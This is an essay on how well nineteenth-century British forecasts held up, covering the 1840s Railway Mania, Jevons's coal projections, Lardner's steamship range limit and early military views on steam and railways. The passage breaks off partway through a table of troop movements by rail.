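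In 1845, anyone with a railway newspaper could have seen that the lines of the 1830s had cost about twice their estimates and were paying dividends of about 5 percent, although their promoters had mostly promised 10 to 15. If revenue had also been twice the estimate, dividends would have been close to those promised.

The outcome of the mid-1830s railway boom also encouraged investors. The boom had looked like an ordinary bubble, and share prices had collapsed. But the companies finished their lines, and by 1844 shareholders who had held on were content. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, describes the boom as wildly speculative but profitable for its investors. People who had called it madness were therefore less persuasive when the next boom came.

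The second boom and the crash that followed became known as the Railway Mania. Parliament authorized 805 miles of railway in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Only about 2,500 miles were open at the end of 1845. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at £44 million, close to the national government's whole budget of about £50 million. Between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, an index of railway share prices fell by 64 percent. Investors included Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters. Charlotte Brontë wrote that her shares had fallen from £120 to £20.

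For the lines authorized in 1845, traffic takers forecast an average profit of 7 percent, while many shareholders expected 10 percent. In August 1846 George Carr Glyn, chairman of the London and North Western Railway, said he thought the company could not keep up its existing dividend of 10 percent. Its shares fell from about £235 to £223 in two days.

The Mania had powerful critics, among them *The Times*, *The Economist* and James Morrison, a member of Parliament. They warned that building so fast would drain capital from the rest of the economy, but they did not deny that the finished lines would be profitable. Morrison even complained that railways would make too much money, because each had a monopoly on its route. Odlyzko points out that a warning about excessive profits could easily have made people want to buy more shares.

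### Counting the same passengers several times

Revenue forecasts made during the Mania were also too high. Promoters of the lines authorized in 1845 expected to spend £40.9 million and take in £4.67 million a year, or 11.4 percent of the cost. Odlyzko applies that ratio to the 4,000 miles of Mania lines open by the end of 1850, at a cost of about £20,000 a mile, and gets expected revenue of £9.1 million a year. The lines earned at most about £6 million, a third less. Lines authorized later did worse. A shareholders' committee of the York and North Midland, in which the Brontës held shares, found that lines authorized before 1845 were earning 7.65 percent after interest on debt, compared with 4.15 percent for those authorized in 1845 and 0.07 percent for those authorized in 1846.

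The most likely cause was double counting. Suppose that 100 people a day go by coach between two distant towns, and that four companies each plan a railway that could take them part of the way. Each company's traffic taker counts the same 100 people and doubles the number. Together the four companies expect 800 passengers a day, although doubling the coach traffic gives only 200. Lawyers in the committee rooms sometimes asked traffic takers whether they had allowed for rival schemes, and they usually said no. The promoters of a branch to Harrogate, for example, expected it to earn £20,000 a year. By the time it was running, there were three lines to Harrogate, and the branch earned £10,557.

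The same flaw had done little harm in the 1830s, when lines were fewer and farther apart. Mill had thought it absurd that both the Great Western and the London and Southampton could be profitable. He was probably thinking of travelers to Devon and Cornwall, who could use either line for part of the journey. Both did well because most of their passengers made short trips that the other line could not serve.

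Few investors understood how local railway traffic was. Lardner reported in 1846 that the average trip was only 15 miles, but they thought most traffic came from the big cities at the two ends of a line. During the Mania they put large sums into promoting "direct" lines, which took the shortest route between two cities and missed many of the towns where the short trips began. Established companies also built branches, or bought them at high prices, hoping the branches would feed passengers onto the main line for long journeys. A manager of the North British Railway wrote in 1855 that its branches had "sucked it financially dry".

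Odlyzko argues that investors could have discovered the double counting by applying the traffic takers' method once to the whole country. The government taxed stagecoaches by route and number of seats, and the official statistician George Porter used the tax records to estimate that coach passengers had traveled about 358 million miles in 1834. Twice that distance at two pence a mile gives just under £6 million a year. Adding goods in the same proportion as in 1845 brings the total to about £9 million. But the traffic takers' estimates for all the lines authorized from 1844 to 1846, together with the revenue of the older lines, came to about £24 million a year by 1850 or 1851, a total that Odlyzko calculated himself and no traffic taker published.

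British railways earned £14.4 million in 1851. Comparing this with £24 million makes the traffic takers look worse than they were, because about half of the newly authorized mileage had not opened. The shortfall of a third on the open lines is a fairer measure. The calculation from coach travel, which allowed for only £9 million, was much too low. It ignored economic growth, which especially increased goods traffic. An investor who made this calculation would have been right to conclude that the separate estimates could not all come true, but would have underrated the railways.

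### Lardner's sum

In October 1846 Lardner published a long survey of railways in the *Edinburgh Review*. In it, he worked out what would have to happen for the new lines to be profitable.

Existing railways, he wrote, took in about £3,000 a mile each year, enough for an average profit of about 5 percent. Parliament had now authorized railways that would bring the system to 9,000 miles. For the whole system to earn as much per mile, the public would have to spend £27 million a year on rail transport. At the current proportions, £17 million would come from passengers and £10 million from goods. The number of passengers would have to rise from 34 million a year to 153 million.

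Total railway revenue in 1845 had been about £6 million. Lardner remarked that the subject opened "many curious and interesting views", then moved on. He never said that the railways would fail to earn enough, so strictly he made no forecast of revenue. He stated a condition for a 5 percent profit, which the railways did not meet. In 1851 they earned about £2,100 a mile on slightly under 7,000 miles of line. They reached £27 million a year only around 1860, with more than 10,000 miles open.

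Lardner's calculation was a better warning than anything in *The Times* because it concerned what would happen after the lines were finished and required no theory of how many people would travel. It came too late to stop Parliament's record session of 1846, but before the peak year of spending. Many newspapers reviewed the article, but Odlyzko found only one British editor who reprinted the passage in a way that suggested he had seen its importance. At least two American writers did understand it. Odlyzko speculates that distance from Britain helped both them and Lardner see the Mania clearly.

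### Morrison's forecast for the 1870s

In a pamphlet of 1846, Morrison proposed that railways should pass to the state after a fixed term, as in France, so that their profits could pay the interest on the national debt, about £28 million a year. Earning that much at 5 percent would require £560 million of capital, and railways had so far cost about £70 million. Morrison was satisfied that "in some 20 or 30 years" railway profits would cover a large proportion of the interest, and he thought they might equal or exceed it.

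Capital invested in British and Irish railways reached £560 million in 1872, 26 years after Morrison's forecast, and profits reached £28 million in 1875, after 29 years. The rate of profit in those years was a little over 4.5 percent. Morrison was also right about the cause, basing his forecast on the "steadily progressive and apparently boundless increase of business" on almost every line. His forecast does well on all four tests, which is rare for one made so far ahead.

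The exact match was partly luck. Morrison took the £28 million from the national debt, not from an estimate of traffic, and he predicted only "a large proportion" of it. A profit of £20 million in 1875 would also have fitted his prediction. But his date was reasonable, because he seems to have thought that the country could afford to spend about £20 million a year on railways, and at that rate the total would have grown from £70 million to £560 million in about 25 years.

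He had believed in continuing growth for at least a decade. In 1836 he told the House of Commons that the next fifty years would bring more progress than the last fifty, and complained that it was making laws for railways as if they were already perfect. Yet he does not seem to have noticed that Mania investors needed similar profits in about five years. On Odlyzko's reconstruction, enthusiasts in 1845 were counting on a network of at least 20,000 miles and revenue of £60 million a year by the early 1850s, though nobody stated this as a forecast. The railways eventually surpassed both figures, but the enthusiasts lost their money because the growth came too late. Britain and Ireland had about 24,000 miles of line at the peak in the early 1920s, and revenue was £109 million in 1905.

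### Growth that nobody expected to last

Revenue on the London and South Western's main line grew by 6.9 percent a year between 1841 and 1846, and by at least 4.8 percent in each year. A modern analyst would expect at least some of that growth to continue. Most people at the time did not, which was partly understandable because the company did not release separate figures for the main line until 1848. Until then, shareholders saw only the total for a company that was adding branches, so they could attribute the increase to the new track. The Stockton and Darlington's dividend also seemed to show that growth came to an end, since it rose from 5 percent to 15 in the 1830s and then fell to 12.5.

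The wider economy gave the same impression, as prices and national income in money terms fluctuated around a fairly steady level between 1830 and 1850. People explained the improvements they did notice as single jumps, such as Watt's engine or Stephenson's locomotive. Malthus and Ricardo had thought about farming in much the same way.

People held this view despite years of contrary figures. Total railway revenue grew by 11 or 12 percent in five of the six years from 1849 to 1854, partly because new lines were opening. The railway newspaper *Herapath* remarked in 1853 that traffic was still increasing on lines that had been open for twelve years, although one would have thought two years enough for a railway to acquire all the traffic it would ever have. In 1855 the North British manager who had complained about the branches wrote that traffic seemed "to have reached their culminating point".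 Self-interest cannot explain these people's mistake, since predicting growth would have pleased their shareholders.

The static view also affected how people valued shares. In the 1860s Darwin worked out what his holding in the Lancaster and Carlisle Railway yielded at a dividend of 11.75 percent, and again at the more usual 10 percent. He made no allowance for the dividend to grow. Odlyzko (2016) finds that only a few people in the 1840s recognized that the prevailing ideas about growth were wrong. He therefore thinks a government-planned network would probably have been even less efficient than the one competing companies built.

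Later investors understood that traffic would grow, but they still lost money. By the mid-1860s railway promoters routinely assumed in their prospectuses that traffic would rise by a fixed percentage every year. According to *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022), the mania that followed in Britain added about as much mileage as the one in the 1840s. It also ended in a crash. Americans had expected rapid growth all along, because their population was increasing by 2.6 percent a year, but they too lost money on many of their railroads.

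If investors in 1845 had believed in growth, they might have paid for even more lines and lost more. They needed to compare the growth in traffic with the growth in the number of railways sharing it, as Lardner did in 1846. He observed that traffic was increasing every year and said that profits would probably rise with it, "unless the further extension of railways should check them".

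## Jevons and the exhaustion of British coal

In 1863 the arms manufacturer William Armstrong asked in a speech to the British Association for the Advancement of Science whether Britain might lose its industrial lead as its most accessible coal ran out. William Stanley Jevons, a little-known young economist, wrote a book in response in three months, according to Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency*.

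The worry about exhaustion arose while Britain was booming and had no shortage of coal. *The Anxiety of Abundance* (Madureira 2012) traces it partly to a few old coalfields that were nearly exhausted, and partly to an 1860 treaty that forbade duties on coal traded with France. Several estimates published between 1792 and 1860 had put Britain's remaining supply at 300 to 400 years. Geologists and colliery owners generally dismissed the fear. They expected miners to dig deeper, waste less and find new seams, and they assumed the country's need for coal would level off.

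In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons asked when the rising price of coal would stop British industry from growing and let countries with cheaper coal overtake it. He called the mines "literally inexhaustible", since nobody could get to the bottom of them, but miners took the shallow coal first, and deeper pits cost more. The coal that supported the iron trade of South Wales and Scotland cost only four or five shillings a ton. Jevons thought that once pits were generally 2,000 feet deep, hardly any coal would sell for less than ten shillings, and manufacturers would pay nearly double for fuel. Few pits were yet that deep. The one at Dukinfield, near Manchester, had taken almost ten years to reach its coal at 2,150 feet.

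### A thousand years or a hundred

The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that Britain had 83,000 million tons of coal within 4,000 feet of the surface. Output in 1861 was 83.6 million tons, so at that rate the coal would last almost a thousand years. But output was growing, and Jevons put the growth at 3.5 percent a year. He calculated that if this continued, output would reach 117.9 million tons in 1871, 466.9 million in 1911 and 2,607.5 million in 1961.

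Projected consumption from 1861 to 1970 totals 102,704 million tons, more than Hull thought Britain had. At this rate of growth, the coal Hull expected to last a thousand years would last about 104. Even if Britain had half as much coal again, the extra would last only eleven or twelve years. Jevons therefore saw little need for an exact estimate of the reserves.

The table compares his figures with actual output. He called them "consumption", but they included exports.

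| Year | Jevons's figure (million tons) | Actual output (million tons) | Actual as a share of Jevons's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 117.9 | 117.4 | 100% |
| 1881 | 166.3 | 154 | 93% |
| 1891 | 234.7 | 185 | 79% |
| 1901 | 331.0 | 219 | 66% |
| 1911 | 466.9 | 272 | 58% |
| 1961 | 2,607.5 | about 200 | 8% |

When the official figure for 1871 came out, The Spectator called its match with Jevons's forecast a curious illustration of "the power of scientific prediction". But the forecast had been tested over only ten years, during which British industry kept expanding much as before. On Crafts's figures, steam was then adding more to productivity growth than in any other period. Richard Price-Williams, an engineer who advised the government on coal, argued that the rapid growth in output was a temporary effect of introducing steam power. Later figures fit his argument, as average growth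 in output fell from 3.9 percent a year between the decades centered on 1860 and 1870 to about 2 percent by the end of the century.

### Why output peaked

Coal did become more expensive to mine. Resilience's *Jevons' coal question* (2011) reports that between 1865 and 1913 the number of miners rose from 315,000 to 1.13 million, while the coal raised per hour of work fell by about a fifth. Miners were working deeper and thinner seams, as Jevons had expected, and mine owners were slow to buy machinery. In 1913, machines still cut only 8.5 percent of British coal.

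Coal prices rose too. A. W. Flux, who edited the third edition of Jevons's book in 1906, compared the export price of coal in 1900–04 with its price in the late 1860s. Excluding a recent export tax, coal cost about 25 percent more, while prices in general had fallen by nearly 30 percent. Coal had therefore become about three-quarters more expensive relative to other goods. But output kept growing, so manufacturers could evidently afford it.

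British coal output peaked in 1913 at a little under 300 million tons. After the First World War, British mines had trouble finding customers. German miners now produced more per hour, Germany was delivering free coal to France and Italy as reparations, and the Royal Navy had switched to oil. By the last quarter of 1925, British mine owners were selling 73 percent of their coal at a loss, according to Resilience. Jevons had feared that manufacturers would be unable to get cheap coal, but in the 1920s British mines could not find enough buyers at a price that covered their costs.

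Output recovered somewhat for ten years after the government nationalized the mines in 1947, and then coal lost much of its market to oil. The last deep mine closed in 2015. By then Britain had mined roughly 25,000 million tons since 1861, less than a third of Hull's estimate.

### Do better engines save coal?

Some of Jevons's critics said that more efficient engines would make up for higher coal prices. Jevons answered that efficiency would increase the total amount of coal burned.

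Suppose a new furnace makes a ton of iron with half the coal. Making iron becomes more profitable, so new firms enter the trade, the price falls and people buy more iron. The industry still uses less coal unless sales at least double, and beyond that it uses more. Jevons expected large increases in demand, because cheap power had so many possible uses. He added that even if one industry burned less, its growth would stimulate others that burned more.

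Jevons drew his evidence from steam engines and the iron industry. Thomas Savery's engine of the 1690s was so wasteful that hardly anyone used one. Jevons wrote that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". By 1859 Cornish engines did roughly seven to ten times as much work with a given amount of coal as the engines of 1769, and Britain burned far more coal in engines. In the Scottish iron industry, the coal needed for a ton of iron had fallen by more than two-thirds, yet the industry's total use had risen tenfold. Iron output had therefore risen at least thirtyfold, and more efficient furnaces can hardly explain all of that. Scottish ironmasters had also begun using a rich local ore, and the railways were buying huge quantities of iron.

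The later record is mixed. Flux's edition gives the royal commissions' figures for what each industry burned.

| Use | 1869 (million tons) | 1903 (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Iron and steel | 32.5 | 28 |
| General manufacturing | 22.8 | 53 |
| Mines | 7.2 | 18 |
| Gas works | 6.3 | 15 |
| Railways | 2.0 | 13 |

The iron and steel industry, one of Jevons's best examples, burned less coal in 1903 than in 1869, although Britain's output of pig iron had risen by more than half. Growth in other uses of coal more than offset this fall, as his argument allowed. But population and incomes were also growing, so we cannot conclude from the totals that efficiency caused the overall increase.

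Jevons's argument that greater efficiency increases coal use failed for British industry as a whole between the wars. In 1941 the economist Hans Singer, quoted by Resilience, calculated that efficiency gains between 1924 and 1935 had left industrial coal use 28 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Cheaper power increases coal use most when many potential users can almost afford it, which was true of steam in 1800 but much less so in 1930. Economists now call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect. It is normally smaller than the saving, and the case where it is larger is called the "Jevons paradox".

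Jevons also applied the argument to two machines that were not yet competitive. He predicted that better engines would soon make sailing ships secondary to steamships, because a ship that burned less coal had more room for cargo. This happened, and for the reason he gave. He also thought that a cheaper engine would make steam plows common. Some British farmers did use them, but horses did most of the plowing until oil-burning tractors replaced them.

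### Why he rejected substitutes

Dionysius Lardner, whose calculation of railway revenue had been a good warning in 1846, had also predicted that electricity and magnetism would make the steam engine obsolete. Jevons thought this mistake inexcusable in a scientist. He said that electricity was a way of distributing power, which something else still had to generate.

Jevons then considered possible substitutes for coal. A windmill gave at most seven horsepower, so the Dowlais ironworks in Wales would have needed about a thousand of them, all idle in calm weather. Water wheels were reliable in good locations, but steam already supplied textile factories with nearly six times as much power as water did. Tidal basins would silt up. Growing enough wood to replace the coal would take forests two and a half times the size of the United Kingdom. He also considered using wind or water power to make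 hydrogen from water, but concluded that the gas would be too bulky to store.

Most of these judgments were sound for the next fifty years. The important mistake was about petroleum. Jevons knew that it burned better than coal for many purposes and that American inventors wanted to use it in ships. But he called it "the Essence of Coal", believing that underground heat had distilled it from coal and that it was much scarcer. It cost about £15 a ton. He concluded that using more petroleum would only use up the coal faster, since people would have to make it from coal.

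The economist John Kay criticizes Jevons for not recognizing the limits of his knowledge and for making recommendations with too much confidence, though he thinks it absurd to blame Jevons for failing to predict the internal combustion engine or the oil of Saudi Arabia. The criticism seems fair. Only six years after Edwin Drake's well in Pennsylvania had started the American oil industry, Jevons wrote that it was unreasonable to expect anything better ever to replace coal.

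Jevons knew of many cases in which one material had replaced another. His book describes how iron replaced wood in machinery, and how British manufacturers began extracting sulfur from iron pyrites when the government in Naples taxed the Sicilian supply too heavily. But he thought cheap coal had made most such changes possible, so he did not expect coal itself to be replaced. He projected a century of growth in demand while assuming that the choice of fuels would stay as it was in 1865. William Crookes later reasoned in a similar way about the land available for wheat.

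Jevons's second argument, which did not depend on the first, was that a substitute for coal could sustain the world's industry and still end Britain's lead. He admitted that somebody might one day collect the power of sunbeams or discover an unknown source of energy. But Britain had an exceptional amount of coal, and there was no reason to think it would have an exceptional amount of whatever came next. This proved true of oil, since the United States had large supplies and Britain imported nearly all the oil it used until the 1970s.

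Jevons was less accurate when he denied that Britain could ever import coal on a large scale. Ships brought bulky raw materials to Britain and left with compact manufactured goods, so they had room to carry coal out cheaply. He also argued that without coal, Britain would have no manufactures to pay for imported fuel. By the early 2000s Britain was importing more coal than it mined, and paying for it by other means.

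### The United States and Germany

Jevons said that other countries' coal output would eventually pass Britain's. He said manufacturing that depended on cheap fuel would move to wherever fuel was cheapest, especially if the people there were "as energetic and ingenious as ourselves". He was thinking mainly of the Americans. In 1860 the United States mined about 14 million tons of coal and Britain mined 80 million, around 60 percent of the world's total.

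The United States passed Britain in coal production in 1899, and by 1903 Britain's share of world output was 27 percent. Most American coal was cheaper at the mine than British coal, and Flux found that the price difference had grown since the 1880s. Jevons had paid too little attention to Germany, where later surveys found very large coal reserves. By 1900 both the United States and Germany were also making more steel than Britain.

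Engerman judges that Jevons came close on the timing of Britain's relative decline but gave the wrong reasons. That is a little harsh, because cheap coal did help American manufacturers, though they also had a much larger home market, plenty of iron ore and, increasingly, oil. Jevons was most clearly wrong about what losing the lead would mean. He expected that if British trade stopped expanding, the country would face "a sore pressure of population" and mass emigration. British coal output was lower in 1961 than in 1913, but people were much better off.

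### Did he make a forecast?

Two royal commissions, appointed in 1866 and 1901, studied the coal supply. According to Flux, both treated Jevons's table as a forecast and concluded that his argument had failed because actual output was lower. Flux replied that Jevons had calculated the figures to show that Britain could never reach them. Jevons had predicted that growth would slow, so the slowdown did not refute him.

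Jevons's text supports Flux. He introduced the 110-year total for coal consumption with the words "always hypothetically", and wrote that he concluded only that "we cannot long maintain our present rate of increase". The label on his graph, quoted by The Victorian Web, also describes the projected curve as showing an impossibility. In 1866 he complained that a newspaper correspondent had credited him with predicting a British population of 576 million in 1961. Some writers still misread his projections as predictions, including Kay, who treats the 1961 coal figure as an estimate of what Britain would need.

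Flux's defense makes Jevons's position very safe, because no country can increase its coal output by 3.5 percent a year forever. The claim is worth scoring only because Jevons attached dates and causes to it. He said the check to growth must become noticeable within a century, and the cost of fuel would rise to a harmful level "perhaps within a lifetime". He also wrote that if the check came within half a century, consumption by then would probably be three or four times its level when he was writing. Steady growth at 3.5 percent would have multiplied output by 5.6 over fifty years, so he clearly expected growth to slow well before then. Output in 1913 was 3.3 times that of 1863.

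| Claim | Direction | Size | Date | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of 117.9 million tons in 1871 | Right | Within 0.5 percent | Right | Right, since industry kept expanding as before |
| Output of 2,607.5 million tons in 1961, if it was a forecast | Right until 1913 | Thirteen times too high | Wrong | Wrong, since growth did not continue |
| An end to rapid growth within a century | Right | Right about a three- or fourfold rise first | Right | Half right. Mining costs rose, but foreign coal, oil and efficiency also cut demand |
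| Other countries overtaking Britain | Right | None given | None given for the overtaking itself | Partly right |

The commissions' own experts had the same difficulty predicting growth. Price-Williams assumed that growth would keep slowing steadily, as it had since the 1870s, but it soon sped up again. Flux projected the recent growth rate of 2 percent a year forward and got 1,500 million tons a year by about 2000. He used this figure to show that growth must slow, as Jevons had done with his own table. Growth stopped eight years after Flux's edition appeared, when most of the coal was still in the ground.

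### Gladstone and the national debt

Jevons concluded that Britain should use its temporary wealth to pay off the national debt and educate its people. John Stuart Mill took up the argument about debt in the House of Commons on 17 April 1866. He said that his own generation, and perhaps the next one or two, could repay the debt more easily than later generations, according to socialscience.international's *When John Stuart Mill Cited William Stanley Jevons*.

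William Gladstone, the chancellor of the exchequer, agreed in his budget speech on 3 May. Hansard's *The Financial Statement* records that he put the debt at £799 million, nearly twelve times the government's annual revenue. He explained that if the coal failed, workers and capital could go abroad but land could not, so the loss would fall chiefly on landowners. The Spectator's *The Budget* described this as one of the amusing points of the speech, since so many of the members listening owned land, and expressed hope that the speech had begun a revolution in financial policy.

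The measure was small. Gladstone had a surplus of £1.35 million and proposed to spend £502,000 of it on converting ordinary debt into terminable annuities, according to The Spectator. A terminable annuity pays the lender a larger sum each year for a fixed period, after which the government owes nothing. Older annuities costing nearly £600,000 a year were about to expire, and Gladstone said he only wanted to keep repayment from slowing down. He also had reasons unrelated to coal, such as the need to be able to borrow in a war.

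Not everyone accepted the link between coal and debt. One writer in The Spectator thought that how long the coalfields would last had little bearing on how the government should use its surplus, and that the present generation's only duty to posterity over coal was to burn it economically. Another, in an article reprinted in The Spectator Australia's *A coalowner on coal* (2019), wrote that "no one out of Laputa legislates for a thousand years hence", a reference to the island of impractical philosophers in *Gulliver's Travels*. Jevons had been writing about the next hundred years, so this critic had missed the effect of compound growth.

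The book had other effects on policy. Resilience credits it with prompting the royal commission of 1866. Jevons also repeated an old demand that owners deposit plans of abandoned mines with the government, so that later miners could avoid flooded workings and recover any coal left behind. Parliament passed a law on this in 1872.

The debt fell for several decades and then rose again, and Flux complained that by 1906 it was nearly back to its 1865 level. The case for repaying it had assumed that later generations would be poorer, but they were richer, and Macaulay was closer to the truth in expecting growth to make the old debt easy to carry. Gladstone's warning about war proved more accurate than the one about coal. He had said that a long war would add to the debt about ten times as fast as peacetime repayments reduced it, which implied some £30 million a year, whereas the First World War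 added more than £1,000 million a year.

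## Steamships, railways and war

Jevons expected steamships to overtake sailing ships because better engines would leave more room for cargo. Thirty years earlier, Dionysius Lardner had doubted that a steamer could go directly from Britain to New York, because marine engines burned so much coal. His doubt became the standard Victorian story about a mistaken expert, though most versions exaggerate what he said.

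### Lardner's limit of 2,000 miles

In the 1836 American edition of his book on the steam engine, Lardner calculated how far a steamer could travel on one load of coal. He took the speed from 51 voyages by Admiralty steamers between Falmouth and Corfu, which averaged 7¼ miles an hour. He put coal use at 10 pounds an hour per horsepower, so going 100 miles took about a sixteenth of a ton per horsepower. He thought a shipbuilder could find room for 1½ tons per horsepower, enough for 2,400 miles. Keeping a quarter of a ton per horsepower in reserve reduced the range to 2,000 miles.

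The direct voyage was about 3,500 miles, so Lardner preferred a crossing in stages. Passengers would travel by rail to Valentia on the west coast of Ireland, take a steamer 1,900 miles to Newfoundland, and go on by way of Halifax. He called his figure the "probable present limit". The sixth edition of the book raised it to 2,500 miles but still held out "little hopes" for the direct route, according to an 1853 article in The Spectator.

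Lardner's own book contained evidence for a longer range. Naval officers had told a parliamentary committee that Welsh coal was much more powerful than the northern English coal he assumed. He accepted that Welsh coal would cut consumption by about a third, which by his method gives 3,000 miles. The engine builder Joshua Field, whose firm later made the engines of the *Great Western*, had told the same committee that marine engines burned 8 pounds of coal an hour, not 10. With both corrections, the range becomes 3,750 miles. Lardner rejected Field's figure because it did not match his own observations.

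The *Great Western*'s designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, had also seen that a larger ship could go farther. A ship with twice the length, breadth and depth can carry eight times as much coal. At the same speed, it meets only about four times the resistance and burns about four times as much coal per mile, so it can go about twice as far. Lardner had considered ships of up to 1,000 tons, with coal for about fifteen days at 160 miles a day. The *Great Western* measured 1,340 tons, and its owners planned to carry coal for twenty-five days. On its first crossing in April 1838, it averaged about 230 miles a day and arrived with some 200 tons of coal left.

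Lardner's worry was reasonable for smaller ships. The 700-ton *Sirius* took nineteen days from Cork, according to Invention & Technology's *The Annihilation Of Time And Space*, and reached New York a few hours before the *Great Western*. It nearly ran out of coal on the way home. A passenger recalled that the crew burned whatever they could spare, and the ship had to stop at Falmouth for more coal.

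James Renwick, who edited the American edition, made a better forecast in his notes to Lardner's text. He wrote that American readers would smile at Lardner's speeds, since boats on the Hudson averaged 15 miles an hour, and he expected a direct steamer to cross the Atlantic in 12 to 15 days. The *Great Western* took a little over 15. Renwick also expected American boats like those on Long Island Sound to make the crossing, but the first regular steamers were British.

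### How the story grew

By March 1837 the London *Nautical Magazine* was crediting Lardner with a "famous prophecy" that going directly from England to New York by steam was as easy as going to the moon. *History of Steam Navigation*, by the American naval officer George Henry Preble, reprints the magazine's claim along with a newspaper report of what Lardner said about steamers at the Bristol scientific meeting of August 1836. According to the report, he denied opposing the project and called the voyage practicable, but urged caution because a failed first attempt would discourage people from trying again.

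The story became more exaggerated after the crossings. In 1853 Scientific American's *Scientific Men Misrepresented* printed a letter in which an American politician, Colonel Benton, said that a scientist's book proving the voyage impossible had just left the press when a steamer arrived. Odlyzko recounts that by 1858 the preacher Henry Ward Beecher had heard that the first steamer carried the proof, though he suspected that this was too good to be true. Scientific American replied to Benton that Lardner had never asserted anything of the kind. That denial was too strong, since the sixth edition of Lardner's book had warned of "mechanical obstacles" to an unbroken voyage.

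People also used the story to defend other inventions. Scientific American's *Scientific Papers* quotes a newspaper that cited Lardner's mistake to rebut people who doubted John Ericsson's new ship, which ran on hot air instead of steam. But the doubters were right, as the engines were too weak and the owners replaced them with steam engines.

Lardner's defense changed over the years. In 1856 he said he had meant only that direct lines could not pay without a large government subsidy. That claim fits the first ten years or so. Samuel Cunard's line started in 1840 with a mail contract worth about £55,000 a year, while the *Great Western*'s owners failed to get one and gave up in 1846. In the 1850s the Inman Line began to make money without a subsidy by carrying emigrants. But Lardner's original argument was about coal. He had applied the performance of existing steamers to a new kind of ship,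 as The Spectator said in 1853, and events proved him wrong within two years. His railway calculation of 1846 was more useful because it started from what investors needed and did not depend on what engines could do.

### What the Admiralty thought of steam

The British Admiralty has a similar reputation for shortsightedness. In a minute supposedly written in 1828, its head, Lord Melville, refused a steamer to carry mail from Malta to the Ionian Islands and said that steam would "strike a fatal blow at the naval supremacy of the Empire". The quotation comes from an 1897 book by Sir John Briggs, a former Admiralty clerk. Global Maritime History's *The Battle for Control of the Royal Navy 1801–1835* says the book still dominates comment on the period.

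The minute is almost certainly not genuine. In a 1980 letter to the *Journal of Naval Engineering*, the naval constructor D. K. Brown quoted the conclusion of N. A. M. Rodger of the Public Record Office "that it was never said". Melville's actual minute on that occasion took the opposite view. Hore (2000) likewise argues in *Lord Melville, the Admiralty and the Coming of Steam Navigation* that Melville's Admiralty embraced modern technology.

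The navy's conduct fits Rodger's conclusion. It had steamers from the early 1820s, and the voyages that Lardner used for his average speed began in 1830. Within about two years of Melville's supposed refusal to provide a steamer for the Ionian Islands, Admiralty steamers were running to Corfu, which is one of those islands. RootsWeb's *Mediterranean Mail Packets* records that the Admiralty bought two more steamers in August 1830. One of them, the *Messenger*, appears in Lardner's list.

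Most of these early steamers were tugs and mail boats. Paddle wheels were easy to hit and took up the space where a warship carried its guns, so the Admiralty had good reasons not to build a battle fleet around them. The screw propeller solved both problems, but the Admiralty misjudged it. In 1837 Ericsson towed several of its members down the Thames behind a screw-driven boat at ten miles an hour. The navy's chief designer, Sir William Symonds, reportedly said afterward that a vessel pushed from the stern would be impossible to steer.

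The Admiralty soon tested the idea again. In March 1838 it asked a rival inventor, Francis Smith, for a trial and then for a larger ship, which he and his partners built. After favorable tests in 1840, it converted a paddle steamer under construction into the screw ship *Rattler*, which it launched in 1843. It tried various screws on the *Rattler* until 1845 and then ordered twenty more screw ships. The *Nautical Magazine* remained doubtful for longer, concluding from one tug-of-war in 1840 that the screw would work only in still water.

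### Shell guns and the "steam bridge"

Wooden warships could survive a lot of solid shot because it mostly made holes the crew could plug. In *Nouvelle force maritime* (1822), the French artillery officer Henri-Joseph Paixhans proposed guns that fired explosive shells on a flat path. He argued that France should put a few of these guns on each of many small steamers, which would cost less than big sailing ships, need fewer trained sailors and make Britain's fleet obsolete. In an 1824 trial, his shells wrecked an old 80-gun ship.

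Paixhans was right about the weapon. Russian shells destroyed an Ottoman squadron at Sinope in 1853, and by 1860 France and Britain had launched armored steam warships. But the change took more than thirty years, and the Russian battleships at Sinope were still sailing ships. He was wrong about who would benefit, because Britain had more shipyards, iron and coal than France and could replace its fleet faster.

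The Arctic explorer Sir John Ross expected steam to play a smaller part. In an 1837 edition of his treatise on steam navigation, he wrote that a future fleet would need nearly as many steamers as sailing ships, mainly to tow the sailing ships in calm weather and in action. His diagrams placed the steamer on the side away from the enemy, as British and French captains did when they bombarded Sevastopol in October 1854. Ross forecast the next war well, but by then both navies were already building battleships with their own engines.

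British politicians worried more about invasion. In July 1845 Lord Palmerston told the House of Commons that steam had made the Channel "nothing more than a river passable by a steam bridge". The Duke of Wellington wrote to the army's chief engineer in January 1847 that an enemy could now land infantry on the south coast in any wind or weather, and that Britain had far too few troops to meet them. A newspaper printed the letter a year later and caused a panic. More scares followed in the 1850s, and from 1860 Palmerston's government built a ring of forts around Portsmouth and other naval bases.

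France never tried to invade, so nobody can say whether it would have worked. Palmerston and Wellington were right that steamers could cross without waiting for the wind, but landing an army was still slow. In September 1854 about 60,000 British, French and Ottoman soldiers landed unopposed in the Crimea. Most of the infantry went ashore on the first day, but the horses, guns and stores took until the fifth. The warnings also gave too little weight to how steam helped the defender. British steamers could watch French ports in any wind, and British railways could bring troops to the coast.

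### List and Moltke on railways

The German economist Friedrich List centered his argument about railways on the advantage they would give defenders. Germany in the 1830s was a collection of separate states in the middle of Europe, and foreign armies had often fought their wars there. List thought a national rail network would make this central position a strength, because troops could travel quickly from the center to any threatened frontier and arrive rested. Invaders would not benefit in the same way, because the defenders would wreck the line as they retreated. He thought that if every country had railways, attacks would have so little chance of success that wars between nations would become rare and might eventually stop.

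Helmuth von Moltke, then a Prussian staff officer, put his savings into the Berlin–Hamburg railway, sat on its board and in 1843 published an essay on how to choose railway routes. He thought spending on railways did more for a country's defense than spending on fortresses. After he became chief of the Prussian General Staff in 1857, his officers drew up timetables for moving the whole army by rail.

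Early attempts to move troops by rail had mixed results. In 1846 Prussia sent 12,000 men with their horses and guns about 200 miles to Kraków in two days. In 1850 Austria took 26 days to move 75,000 men about 150 miles toward the Prussian border, and the men could have walked there as quickly. The line had a single track and too few wagons, and nobody had planned the movement.

| Year | Movement by rail | Men | Time | Men per day |
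|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | Austrian army toward Prussia | 75,000 | 26 days | 2,900 |
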